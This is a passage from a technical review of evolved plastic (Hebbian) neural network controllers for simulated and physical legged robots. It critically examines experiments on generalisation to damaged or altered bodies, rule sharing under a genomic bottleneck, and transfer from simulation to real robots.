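The injured Ants are mirror images of each other. If a controller walks well with a damaged right leg, swapping its left and right sensor readings and motor commands and reversing its sideways measurements should make it walk equally well with a damaged left leg. The best possible distance is therefore the same on both bodies, so the drop from 1,132 to 471 cannot come from the held-out body being harder to move, an explanation that few tests on unseen bodies can rule out so simply.

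The static network travelled 1,431 units with a damaged right leg, so at least that distance is possible with a damaged left one. The plastic network reached about a third of it, which gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement remained.

But the same symmetry makes the test narrow. The held-out Ant has no new limb length, no greater damage and no second injury. Success on it is evidence that a controller can transfer from one front leg to the other, which is a much smaller claim than general robustness to damage.

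The training set may have made the static network worse at this test. A controller rewarded for walking with a damaged right front leg could learn to rely heavily on the left one, which is the leg damaged in the held-out body. Training a static network on the intact Ant alone and testing it with a damaged left front leg would help to check this. If it walked much further than 68 units, the collapse would be due more to the choice of training injury than to fixed weights.

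### The threshold and the choice of controllers

Najarro and Risi counted a body as "solved" if the robot moved steadily away from its starting point and covered at least 100 units, about a twelfth of the plastic network's distance on the intact Ant. The plastic controller in the table would pass a much higher threshold, but the number of successful runs depends on where the threshold is set, because a controller that covers 110 units counts the same as one that covers 471.

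A yes-or-no result also overstates how clearly the static network failed. If its ± 56 is a standard deviation over trials and the distances are roughly normally distributed, the robot travelled more than 100 units in over a quarter of that network's trials.

A more serious problem is how the controllers in the table were selected. The table shows the best result that Najarro and Risi obtained on each body, all from one run of evolution. If they chose the controller for the last row by its distance on the left-leg body, they used that body to choose between finished controllers, so it was not fully held out. They applied the same procedure to both networks, but picking the best result favours the network whose results vary more.

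Suppose two methods both average 200 units on a held-out body, but the standard deviation across runs is 50 for the first and 200 for the second. If the results are normally distributed, the best of five runs would average about 260 for the first method and 430 for the second. A table of best results would then show a large difference between methods that are equally good on average.

Najarro and Risi report that the plastic network's results on the unseen body had high variance. Some of its solutions generalised and others did not, and they could not explain why. The ± figures in the table measure variation across repeated trials of the chosen controllers, not variation between solutions. A hundred trials can establish that one plastic controller walks further than one static controller, but they provide almost no information about what another training run would produce.

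The number of runs is also small. The final paper gives it as three in one place and five in another. The static network failed on the unseen body in every run. With three runs of each method, even success in every plastic run would be only moderate evidence that plasticity helps. If the method made no difference and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would be plastic runs one time in 20. With five runs of each, the equivalent chance is one in 252, but the acknowledged failures of some plastic solutions make it doubtful that every plastic run succeeded.

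### Plasticity, memory or size

Even a reliable difference between these two networks would not show what caused it. The plastic network's weights change in response to what happened earlier in the trial, which gives it a form of memory that the static, feedforward network lacks. The plastic network also has five times as many evolved parameters, and it has to work from a different random starting point in every trial, which might itself discourage dependence on exact details.

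Najarro and Risi later repeated the experiment with Rasmus Berg Palm, adding more bodies and an LSTM, which has fixed weights but also a memory. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, they trained each network on four Ants and tested it on a fifth whose front legs were 50 per cent longer than normal. The table gives average distances.

| Body | Static | LSTM | Plastic |
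|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,545 | 1,097 | 928 |
| Left front leg damaged | 839 | 1,374 | 1,102 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,891 | 1,240 | 981 |
| Rear legs 50 per cent longer | 1,197 | 806 | 741 |
| Front legs 50 per cent longer (held out) | 202 ± 174 | 314 ± 115 | 364 ± 131 |

The static network walked with either front leg damaged once it had trained on both injuries. A single controller with fixed weights can therefore handle both, and the 68 units in the earlier test reflect what that network had trained on. The static network also went further with a damaged right leg than with no damage, as it had in the first version of the original paper, so an injury in the simulator evidently doesn't always make the body harder to move.

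On the long front legs, the plastic network kept 39 per cent of its average training distance, close to the 40 per cent in the original experiment. The LSTM kept 28 per cent and the static network 15 per cent. The LSTM's 314 units account for about two thirds of the plastic network's lead over the static one, so much of that lead may come from having a memory of any kind. But the LSTM also has more weights to optimise than the static network, so this comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of size either.

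In Urzelai and Floreano's robot experiments, however, the fixed-weight networks had recurrent memory and a much longer genetic code than the plastic ones, yet did worse under every change. This is some evidence that plasticity adds more than memory or a larger number of evolved parameters, but the task and the optimiser were too different to settle the matter for the Ant.

The long-legged Ant was also a more demanding test than the damaged left leg. Reversing an Ant with long rear legs gives one with long front legs, but reverses the direction of travel. A mirrored version of the gait learned in training would therefore move the robot backwards, so no training body provided a ready-made solution. However, the spreads in the table overlap considerably, and they come from 100 samples of each trained model rather than from separate training runs. The advantage did not extend to the other task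 in the same paper, a car-racing game, where all three kinds of network did well on the unseen variation.

Najarro and Risi regarded their method as an incomplete answer to unforeseen damage. They hypothesised that an agent would generalise robustly only if it trained on diverse bodies with randomised damage. Such training would bring back part of the problem Urzelai and Floreano had hoped to avoid, because someone would again have to decide in advance which kinds of damage to include.

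## Thirty slightly shortened legs and fewer learning rules

Najarro and Risi expected robust plastic controllers to need training on many damaged bodies. Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, trained only on the standard Ant and instead reduced the number of learning rules in the controller. They started with the same kind of plastic network, in which each of 12,288 connections has its own ABCD rule, and made connections share rules until 384 remained. They tested the controllers on 30 Ants with slightly shorter legs.

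### The genomic bottleneck

The reason for sharing rules comes from biology. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argued that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. Its genome must therefore carry much of the information needed to wire a working brain, but a genome is far too small to list every connection, so it can only hold rules for making them. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the human genome at about 10⁹ bits and the wiring of the human cortex at 10¹⁵ bits or more.

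Zador called this compression the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting. He illustrated overfitting with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line through these points continues to 10, but a polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all four and then continue to 42 or any other number. A genome with room only for general rules may be unable to encode details that happened to suit past conditions.

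Najarro and Risi's network has no bottleneck of this kind, because its 61,440 evolved coefficients outnumber its weights five to one. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi asked whether such a network learns during a trial, or whether each rule just encodes a specific course of change for one connection. If the rules mostly do the latter, a network with fewer rules should generalise better to new bodies.

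### Evolve and Merge

Pedersen and Risi's method, Evolve and Merge, reduces the number of rules gradually.

1. Evolve a separate rule for every connection for 600 generations.
2. Treat each rule as a point whose coordinates are its five coefficients, and use K-means clustering to sort the points into half as many groups. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
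3. Give all the connections in a group one shared rule.
4. Evolve the smaller set of rules for 200 generations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 384 rules remain.

Suppose two rules both have C = 0, D = −0.2 and η = 0.5, but one has A = 0.9 and B = 0.1 while the other has A = 0.7 and B = 0.3. Averaging them gives a shared rule with A = 0.8 and B = 0.2. When the sending neuron's activity is 0.8 and the receiving neuron's is 0.5, the original rules raise their weights by 0.12 and 0.16, and the shared rule raises both by 0.14. Merging similar rules therefore changes the network's behaviour only a little at each step, and evolution can repair some of the damage over the next 200 generations.

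Five halvings reduce the number of rules from 12,288 to 384 and the number of coefficients from 61,440 to 1,920. The procedure takes 600 + 5 × 200 = 1,600 generations, which Pedersen and Risi say is no more than were used without it. It does not reduce the computation needed for the first stage, because evolution still has to tune the full set of rules before the first merge.

The figure of 1,920 also omits part of the controller's description. At 32 bits each, 1,920 coefficients take 61,440 bits. Recording which of the 384 rules each connection uses takes about 8.6 bits per connection, or roughly 105,000 more bits. The complete description is about 12 times smaller than the original, compared with 32 times for the coefficients alone. Evolution does not tune the list of assignments directly, so the list may add less scope for overfitting than its size suggests.

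### The thirty test bodies

The lower part of each leg on the standard Ant is 0.40 units long. Pedersen and Risi shortened it by 2.5 to 12.5 per cent, to 0.39, 0.38, 0.37, 0.36 or 0.35, and applied each length to six combinations of legs. Training used only one leg length, so every test body lies outside the training range, though not far outside. Palm, Najarro and Risi held out an Ant with front legs 50 per cent longer than normal, a change at least four times as large as any of these.

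The 30 bodies are also similar to one another. All have shortened lower legs, and none has a longer leg, a heavier torso or a jammed joint. A controller that tolerates one cut of 0.02 will probably tolerate a similar cut elsewhere, so good scores on these 30 bodies are weaker evidence of general robustness than good scores on 30 unrelated changes would be.

On these bodies, only distance counted towards the score, so a controller could not earn points by standing still.

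Pedersen and Risi ran evolution five times for each type of controller. The table gives average scores over the five runs, with the generalisation gap in the last column.

| Controller | Standard Ant | 30 shortened Ants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3,513 | 2,095 | 1,418 |
| Small static | 3,040 | 923 | 2,117 |
| Static, input noise 0.1 | 3,020 | 2,256 | 764 |
| Plastic, one rule per connection | 2,528 | 2,173 | 355 |
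| Plastic, 1,536 rules | 2,631 | 2,323 | 308 |
| Plastic, 384 rules | 2,516 | 2,267 | 249 |

The gaps are somewhat uncertain, because scores on the shortened bodies count only distance, while scores on the standard Ant may include other rewards. A large bonus for staying upright seems unlikely, however. If the standard score included one point for each of 1,000 steps, the plastic controllers with one rule per connection would have earned only about 1,528 points by walking on the body they trained on, less than the 2,173 they earned on bodies they had never tried. Comparisons within a column do not depend on whether the two scores include the same rewards.

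The plain static network was best on the standard Ant by a wide margin. On the shortened bodies, its average fell slightly below that of every plastic network in the table. This failure was much milder than the one in the test with one injured leg held out, where an agent with a static network barely moved.

Reducing the number of rules seems to have helped a little. The clearest comparison is between 384 rules and one rule per connection, because the two did almost equally well on the standard Ant, while the 384-rule controllers scored 94 points more on the shortened bodies. Controllers with 1,536 rules beat those with one rule per connection by 150 points on the shortened bodies, but also by 103 points on the standard Ant. Part of their lead on new bodies may therefore come from walking better in general, perhaps because evolution had fewer coefficients to tune.

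Merging more rules did not always improve the score. Controllers with 3,072 rules averaged 2,244 on the shortened bodies. The average rose with 1,536 rules and dropped slightly with 384. If someone chose 1,536 rules because of these scores, the 30 bodies would no longer be held out.

### How many runs a small lead needs

Most of these leads are small for five runs. If runs of both methods have the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is s√(2/5), or 0.63s. A difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it exceeds about 2.3 standard errors. A lead of 150 points is therefore significant only if s is below about 103, and the 67-point difference between 1,536 rules and the noisy static network only if s is below about 46, which is 2 per cent of the score.

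Controllers for this robot can vary by more than that. In *Neuron-centric Hebbian Learning*, Ferigo, Cunegatti and Iacca (2024) evolved another type of plastic controller for the Ant ten times and report a score of 1,148 ± 98, a spread of about 9 per cent. Testing on more bodies would not account for this variation between runs, because all 30 scores from one run come from the same controller.

The small static network scored 1,172 points less than the plain static network on the shortened Ants. This result is much less sensitive to chance, because the difference would pass the same test even if runs varied by 800 points.

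### Fewer parameters without plasticity

The small static network had the worst score on the shortened bodies and the largest gap, which suggests that having few parameters is not enough to prevent overfitting.

Its training score did not predict this. On the standard Ant, it scored about the same as the static network with input noise (3,040 and 3,020 points), but on the shortened bodies it scored less than half as much.

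Making a static network smaller is a different restriction from making plastic connections share rules. The smaller network has fewer weights with which to produce a gait, while a plastic network with 384 rules still has 12,288 weights, which can all differ because the neurons they connect have different activities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that not every reduction in parameters helps, but it doesn't isolate what is useful about sharing rules. A full-size static network whose connections share a small set of evolved weights would be a closer comparison.

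### Input noise as a rival to plasticity

The static network with noise added to its sensor readings weakens the case for plasticity the most. It beat the plastic network with one rule per connection by 492 points on the standard Ant and 83 on the shortened ones. Compared with the 384-rule network, it scored 504 points higher on the standard body and only 11 lower on the shortened ones.

Pedersen and Risi state in the caption to their results that every reduced set of rules beat every static network on the new bodies, but the noisy static network scored 2,256 and the network with 3,072 rules scored 2,244. Although the 12-point difference is far too small to matter in itself, it makes the advantage of merged rules look less general than the caption suggests.

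Noise in the sensor readings might help because evolution then tends to favour controllers with gentler responses. If a controller turns a reading s into a command f(s), a small error e changes the command by about f′(s) × e, where f′(s) is the steepness of the response. When every reading is noisy, a very steep response produces erratic commands and usually a lower score. A slightly shorter leg also shifts the readings, so a controller with gentler responses should change its commands less and may keep walking.

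This explanation is limited because a short leg changes how the robot moves as well as what its sensors register, and its effects persist, while random noise does not. A gentle response can also be too weak, as with the pole whose controller pushed back with too little torque. Noise is most likely to help with small changes, and the changes to these 30 bodies are all small.

The result is also relevant to Urzelai and Floreano's argument that training with noise works only when a designer can guess what will change. The noise in this experiment contained no information about leg length. The designer still had to choose its strength, but did not need to predict which leg would be shorter.

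The static network has fixed weights and no memory, so it cannot detect a new body and can only tolerate the change. If tolerance is enough to reach 2,256 points, a plastic network's score of 2,267 does not by itself show that its weights adapted to the shorter legs. The plastic networks may have become tolerant for a related reason, because they had to walk from different random starting weights in every trial.

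### The size of the change

Scores fall as the legs get shorter, and Pedersen and Risi note that the size of the change chosen for a test affects which method looks better. The averages show how this could happen. The static network starts almost 1,000 points ahead of the plastic network with one rule per connection, but is 78 points behind on average across all 30 bodies.

Suppose, for illustration, that both scores fall in a straight line as the legs shorten and that the two columns of the table use the same measure. Each network's average over the five lengths would then equal its score at the middle length of 0.37. The static network would lose about 473 points for each 0.01 cut in leg length, and the plastic network about 118. The two networks would score the same at a length just above 0.37.

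| Lower-leg lengths tested | Static | Plastic, one rule per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 and 0.38 only | 2,804 | 2,351 |
| All five | 2,095 | 2,173 |
| 0.36 and 0.35 only | 1,386 | 1,996 |

Testing only the two smallest cuts would lead a researcher to conclude that the static network was more robust, while testing only the two largest would lead to the opposite conclusion, even if the scores were measured correctly. Real declines may not be linear, and an average can hide a sudden collapse. A network that kept most of its score down to 0.37 and then collapsed could have the same average as one that got steadily worse, but they would require different precautions on a real robot.

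### Why starting with few rules fails

Pedersen and Risi also evolved controllers that had only 500 rules from the start. These did worse than controllers that started with one rule per connection and merged them down to 384. Having few rules is evidently not enough, and how evolution arrives at them also matters.

Palm, Najarro and Risi had a much more severe version of the same problem when they tried to evolve a small set of rules and the assignment of rules to connections at the same time. Each connection had an adjustable probability of using each rule. One version had 384 rules, the same number that Evolve and Merge ends with, but it averaged only 2 units of distance on the standard Ant, compared with 928 units with one rule per connection.

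Their method limited the number of rules but not the number of parameters. With 384 rules and 12,288 connections, the optimiser had to adjust about 4.7 million numbers for the probabilities alone. These barely moved from their starting values, which made every rule almost equally likely. The estimated gradients for the probabilities were about a hundred times smaller than those for the rules.

Switching the optimiser to Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, raised the distance to 555 in a version with 96 rules. Assigning the rules at random and keeping the assignments fixed also helped, but the results were still much worse than with one rule per connection. Both improvements suggest that the search was at least part of the difficulty.

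Palm, Najarro and Risi describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which it is hard to improve a rule before knowing which connections will use it, and hard to assign connections before the rules do anything useful. Evolve and Merge avoids this by first evolving rules that work in their own places, then grouping those that turn out alike. Palm, Najarro and Risi also suggest a link with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network is easier to train because it is more likely to contain a small part with a lucky starting point. Starting with 12,288 rules may similarly give evolution more chances to find useful ones.

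The failure leaves the bottleneck hypothesis mostly untested, because a controller that can't walk on its training body has no walking ability to transfer to another body.

### Other ways to share rules

Starting small can work if the rules have a suitable structure. Ferigo and colleagues gave each neuron five coefficients and calculated the rule for every connection from the two neurons it joins:

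change in w = ½(η_i + η_j) × (A_i·a_i + B_j·a_j + C_i·C_j·a_i·a_j + D_i·D_j)

Here a_i and a_j are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. Connections can still follow different rules, but the Ant network needs only 228 × 5 = 1,140 coefficients, fewer than remain after Evolve and Merge, and it doesn't have to learn which rule to assign to each connection.

Ferigo and colleagues report that these controllers performed comparably to controllers with a rule for every connection, but their statistical evidence is weaker than they suggest. They took a p-value of 0.26, from an equivalence test with a 10 per cent margin, as support for equivalence. In the usual form of that test, only a small p-value supports equivalence, so 0.26 leaves the question open. They evolved controllers for simulated soft robots as well as the Ant, but did not test any of them on an altered body. Their results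 therefore show that a compact set of rules can produce a gait, but not that it generalises better.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, tested generalisation on randomly generated mazes rather than new bodies. An agent had eight attempts at each maze and could improve as it learned the layout. They compared a full set of plasticity rules, a version of Evolve and Merge, and rules built from separate coefficients for each neuron. All three coped reasonably well with 2,048 new mazes, but the neuron-based rules did best. Evolve and Merge did worse than the neuron-based rules in the small and medium mazes, despite having the same number of evolved parameters.

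That comparison is somewhat unfair to Evolve and Merge. Wang and colleagues merged only once, from 20,224 coefficients to 1,144, whereas Pedersen and Risi halved the number five times and let the agents recover through further evolution after each merge. Wang and colleagues also ran each method only twice.

Their results suggest a limit to compression. A small network with 2,119 evolved parameters did very well in the small and medium mazes, but performance dropped markedly in networks with 809 and 707. Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps to have few evolved parameters and many weights that can change, within limits. They suggest that compact rules do better than the full set because a large set may overfit the training mazes or be harder for evolution to optimise. Either explanation could also apply to Pedersen and Risi's 1,536 rules.

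### Compressing the weights themselves

The bottleneck idea does not require plasticity and can be applied directly to a network's weights. More recently, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one that recognised handwritten digits. The small network had 322 times fewer parameters than the larger one. Before any further training, the larger network classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network.

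When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the compressed network on a related task, recognising clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. They had more success with a larger network that learned to recognise objects such as cars and cats, then house numbers. Compressed weights in its first one or two layers gave it a better start on house numbers than uncompressed weights did, but compressed weights in its last two layers made it worse than starting from scratch. The benefit therefore depended on whether the compressed layers held features that both tasks could use. By analogy, shared rules might transfer well between two Ants of slightly different proportions, and less well to a robot that has to move differently.

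Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested robustness more directly. They trained networks of repeated modules to remember sequences of binary digits, used a small network to generate the connections between modules, and then added random disturbances to those connections. Networks with generated connections kept more of their accuracy than directly trained ones when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. Larger modules made both types more robust.

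Hamidi and colleagues applied disturbances of the same absolute size to both types, although their connection weights differed in scale. The same disturbance is proportionally smaller when the weights are larger, so some of the difference in robustness could come from scale. Disturbing a network's weights is also a different test from changing the body it controls, which leaves the controller intact but changes the effects of its commands.

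## From simulation to physical beetle-like and gecko-like robots

Of the plastic controllers described so far, only those on Urzelai and Floreano's wheeled robots ran outside simulation. Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, evolved plastic controllers for simulated legged robots modelled on a dung beetle and a gecko, then ran them on the physical robots without further training.

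### The physical robot as a held-out body

A simulated robot and the machine it represents are different bodies, even if they have the same legs and joints. If m_sim is the simulated robot and m_real the physical one, training maximises J(c, m_sim), but what matters is J(c, m_real). Leung and colleagues name three differences that may have affected their beetle-like robot: mass distribution, joint properties and friction with the ground. The simulated robot's mass was more symmetrical than the real one's, from left to right and from head to rear.

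The change from a simulated to a physical robot is harder to describe than a shortened leg because many properties differ at once, often by unknown amounts. Some of them, such as floor friction, depend on the surroundings as well as the body. If a controller fails on the physical robot, we cannot tell from the failure alone which difference caused it.

*Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) says that researchers mostly deal with this gap by either randomising the simulator or making it more accurate. Leung and colleagues did not randomise the terrain, the robot's physical properties or leg damage, and they note that realistic simulations take a lot of work to build. They wanted to find out whether plastic weights could cope without randomisation or a more accurate simulator.

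High scores in simulation are weak evidence that a controller will work on a physical robot. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026) trained a network of artificial spiking neurons to control a full-size humanoid. The simulated robot stayed upright in every test, but the physical one took real steps for only three to nine seconds, and every trial ended in a fall.

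### Three controllers for a six-legged robot

The beetle-like robot has six legs with three motorised joints each. Its controller receives 27 readings (18 joint angles, six foot contacts and three body angles) and returns 18 target joint angles. Leung and colleagues used an evolution strategy with 1,024 candidates per generation for 500 generations. They rewarded forward speed and subtracted points when the body tilted by more than about 22 degrees or turned more than about 26 degrees off course.

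Leung and colleagues compared a static feedforward network, a plastic network with the same layers and an LSTM. The feedforward network has 27 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 18 = 4,352 weights. The plastic network has five evolved coefficients for each of those connections. They chose the LSTM's size to give it about as many evolved parameters as the plastic network, so the number of parameters alone is unlikely to explain a difference between the two.

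| | Feedforward | LSTM | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved parameters | 4,352 | 22,686 | 21,760 |
| Values that change while walking | 0 | 120 | 4,352 |
| Result on the physical robot | barely moved | barely moved | about 7 cm/s at best |

The three networks trained about equally well over five runs each, with the LSTM slightly ahead at the end. Leung and colleagues then tried the top three controllers of each kind on the real robot for 20 seconds. The fastest plastic controller would have covered about 1.4 metres in that time. With the feedforward and LSTM controllers, the robot moved slowly and did not keep a straight line.

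Leung and colleagues chose these controllers by training reward, so the physical robot was held out. The fastest plastic controller on the robot had ranked second among the plastic controllers in training. It also responded clearly to its sensors, starting the legs when someone put the robot on the floor and stopping them when someone picked it up.

Three controllers of each kind are very few, though. If two of ten LSTMs could walk on the real robot, a random choice of three would miss both 47 per cent of the time. Choosing by training reward could make this worse, because the highest scorers may rely most on details of the simulator.

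### Keeping the weights within bounds

The ABCD rule adds an increment to each weight at every step and doesn't limit the weight's magnitude. For example, a weight that falls by 0.05 per step falls by 25 over a 500-step trial. Weights that large push a neuron's output to one end of its range almost regardless of the sensor readings.

To prevent this, Leung and colleagues divide every weight in a layer by the layer's largest absolute weight after each update:

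w_new = w / max|w|

Dividing a layer's weights by its largest absolute weight turns 1, 2 and 3 into 0.33, 0.67 and 1. All weights stay between −1 and 1 and keep their signs and relative sizes. The researchers also tried subtracting the layer's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which would turn these weights into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Dividing by the largest weight gave better training results. The second method can change a weight's sign, which may partly explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

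The division also reduces the effect of older updates. If each update raises the largest weight from 1 to 1.1, dividing by 1.1 at every step shrinks an update's effect to 15 per cent of its original size after 20 steps. The weights then depend mostly on recent movement, which should help when the body is unfamiliar.

*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* reports a larger test of the same method, with 16 runs on each of four simulated robots. Dividing by the largest weight raised the average score from 2,466 to 3,713 on a one-legged hopper, from 3,033 to 4,533 on a two-legged walker and from 3,370 to 6,385 on HalfCheetah, a running robot that moves in a vertical plane. It made little difference on a swimming robot. These scores are from the training bodies, so they are evidence that normalisation helps evolution find good rules, but not that it helps with new bodies.

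Normalisation also complicates the comparison on the beetle-like robot, because only the plastic network had it. Normalisation keeps the weights small, which limits how sharply a controller reacts to its sensor readings. This may help on a new body, as training with input noise seemed to help the Ant. A static network with the same limit on its weights would be a useful control.

### Locked legs on the gecko-like robot

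The gecko-like robot has four legs with four joints each. Leung and colleagues evolved a plastic network for it in simulation on flat ground, then recorded the physical robot walking one metre five times. They also tested the robot on wooden blocks of different heights and with one or two legs locked in their default position. The table gives approximate speeds.

| Condition | Speed | Share of speed on flat ground |
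|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, no damage | 12 cm/s | 100% |
| Uneven blocks | 6 cm/s | 50% |
| Left front leg locked | 5 cm/s | 42% |
| Right hind leg locked | 5 cm/s | 42% |
| Both front legs locked | 4 cm/s | 33% |

These tests are demanding in one respect, because the controller had to handle an injury and the change from simulation to reality at the same time. With both front legs locked, it lost control of half its joints and received no useful movement readings from them.

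But Leung and colleagues tested no other kind of network on this robot, so we can't attribute the speeds to plasticity. A locked leg still holds the body up, so the robot might also move forward if the controller kept sending its usual commands to the other legs. An easy check would be to lock a leg and replay the joint commands recorded on flat ground. If the robot still reached 5 cm/s, it would not need to adapt to walk at that speed.

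*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* compares plastic networks with controllers trained by PPO on damaged robots in simulation. The researchers trained both kinds of controller on an intact Ant and on Ants with either front leg shortened, then tested them on Ants with either rear leg shortened. Over 15 runs of each method, PPO did better on the training bodies and the plastic networks did better on the unseen ones. The comparison did not include a network with memory.

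Memory can help with this kind of injury too. In *Toward task generalization via memory augmentation in meta-reinforcement learning* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot with a memory-based controller turned and stepped sideways to compensate when a joint failed during testing. With a feedforward controller, the robot took small, cautious steps and often failed to reach the goal.

### The ratio of changing to fixed values

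Leung and colleagues suggest that the plastic network transferred better than the LSTM because a larger share of its values changes while the robot moves. It has one changing weight for every five evolved coefficients. The LSTM has one changing value for every 189 evolved parameters, since each of its 60 units carries two numbers from one step to the next, for a total of 120.

In a recurrent network with N neurons, the number of changing values grows in proportion to N, but the number of fixed weights grows in proportion to N². In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that such a network has too many fixed parameters and too little memory, so it tends to store solutions to its training tasks instead of learning a general way to solve new ones.

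Kirsch and Schmidhuber therefore wanted far more changing values than fixed ones. Their system has about 257,200 changing values and 2,400 fixed ones, a ratio of 107 to 1. Leung and colleagues' plastic network instead has five times as many fixed values as changing ones. If the ratio explains that network's success, a ratio well below the one Kirsch and Schmidhuber recommended must be enough.

Resizing the LSTM would not be a good test. With N units, 27 inputs and 18 outputs, it has 2N changing values and, leaving out bias terms, 4N(N + 27) + 18N fixed weights, or one changing value for every 2N + 63 fixed weights. Even with a single unit, the ratio would be only 1 to 65.

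Making the plastic connections share rules would be better, because this reduces the number of evolved coefficients without reducing the number of changing weights. If the 4,352 connections shared 136 rules, the controller would have 680 coefficients, and the ratio of changing weights to coefficients would be 6.4 to 1. If the hypothesis is right, such controllers should walk better on the real robot, provided they did equally well in simulation. Pedersen and Risi's merged controllers for the Ant had the same 32-fold increase in this ratio, but their average score on shortened bodies was only about 4 per cent higher. This is evidence against the ratio being the main cause, although slightly shorter legs are probably a milder change than a move to a real robot.

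Random starting weights could also explain the plastic network's success, as they could on the Ant. Leung and colleagues considered this but noted that the LSTM overfitted even though its memory also started from random values. The two kinds of randomness differ, however, because an LSTM can overwrite a slightly different starting memory within a few steps, while the plastic network has to build all of its working weights from a new starting point in each trial. Evolving plastic controllers with one fixed set of starting weights would separate the effect of this randomness from that of plasticity.

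### What randomisation does for a network with memory

Leung and colleagues did not train either rival network with domain randomisation, the usual remedy for the failure they observed. An earlier experiment on Cassie, a physical two-legged robot, suggests how much randomisation matters. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train ten LSTMs and ten feedforward networks with randomisation, and ten of each without. They varied 61 properties of the simulated robot, including the mass and damping of its joints and the position of its centre of mass. The table gives average walking times, with trials stopped at 40 seconds.

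| Controller | Ten simulated variants | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 14.8 s | 12.3 s |
| LSTM | 23.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Feedforward, randomised | 22.1 s | not tried |
| LSTM, randomised | 40.0 s | 40.0 s |

Without randomisation, the LSTMs earned much higher training rewards than the feedforward networks but did no better on the real robot. Only two of the ten LSTMs trained this way walked for the full 40 seconds, while all ten trained with randomisation did. The feedforward networks trained with randomisation were so shaky that Siekmann and colleagues did not run them on the robot, in case they damaged it.

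The Cassie results are a serious problem for the ratio hypothesis. The LSTMs for Cassie had 512 changing values and roughly 220,000 fixed weights, or one changing value for every 435 weights. That ratio is less than half that of the LSTM that barely moved the beetle-like robot, yet the Cassie LSTMs transferred every time once their training included varied bodies. A high ratio may still help a controller trained on one body, but a low ratio evidently doesn't prevent transfer.

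The success of randomisation depended on knowledge of the real robot. Siekmann and colleagues believed that Cassie's centre of mass differed from the simulated one, so they varied it aggressively, and they widened the range of any other property that seemed both important and inaccurately simulated. Cassie was therefore less strictly held out than the beetle-like robot. The best argument for the plastic controllers is still that they worked on the beetle-like robot without any such guesses.

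Leung and colleagues also cite *MetaLoco*, a study of four-legged robots by Zargarbashi, Di Giuro and colleagues (2024), as evidence that recurrent memory combined with domain randomisation generalises best to unseen bodies. *MetaLoco* trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on 32 simulated robots, generated by multiplying the dimensions and masses of two commercial robots' parts by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. The controllers were then tested on 40 new robots.

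The GRU earned slightly more reward than a feedforward network trained on the same 32 robots, by about 5 per cent at the lowest walking speeds and less than 1 per cent at the highest. Its gait was also steadier, with roughly half as much sideways tilt. A feedforward controller trained without varied bodies could not control the new robots at all. Training on varied bodies therefore seems to have produced most of the gain in reward, while memory seems mainly to have improved the gait.

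Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran the GRU on three physical robots that were not in the training set. For these tests they added randomised friction, motor delays, sensor noise and pushes. They did not run a version without these additions on the robots, so the experiment does not show how much the randomised physics contributed. Two of the three robots were the commercial models from which they had generated the training bodies, so those two robots' measurements lay well inside the training range.

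*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* gives firmer figures for physical robots left out of training. Its QWM controller, which receives a description of the body, was tested on two such robots for ten one-minute trials each, and neither fell. Ordinary PPO controllers trained specifically for each robot also had no falls, and QWM's errors in following speed commands were within about 10 per cent of theirs.

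A static controller can sometimes transfer to a real robot without randomisation. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained one with no randomisation for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. On flat ground it did about as well as two controllers trained with randomisation, but the robot fell in nine of ten trials when crossing the side of a slope. With a controller trained on slopes, the robot either crossed or stopped partway. The failure of the static networks on the beetle-like robot may therefore be due as much to that robot and its simulator as to fixed weights.

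Naik and colleagues trained a controller with randomised body properties and friction in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This also somewhat weakens Leung and colleagues' objection that randomisation lengthens training.

The missing experiment is to evolve all three networks for the beetle-like robot with and without randomisation, and to test every resulting controller on the physical robot. If a randomised LSTM walked as well as the plastic network, plasticity would be one of several ways to transfer a controller from simulation to the physical robot, useful mainly when nobody knows what to randomise. If the plastic network also improved with randomisation, the two methods would be complementary, a possibility that Leung and colleagues plan to investigate.

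## Whether changing weights learn the new body or drive the gait

A plastic network's weights keep changing while the robot walks. These changes may adapt the starting weights to the robot's body, after which they could stop. Or the weights may rise and fall with every stride and so produce part of the walking rhythm.

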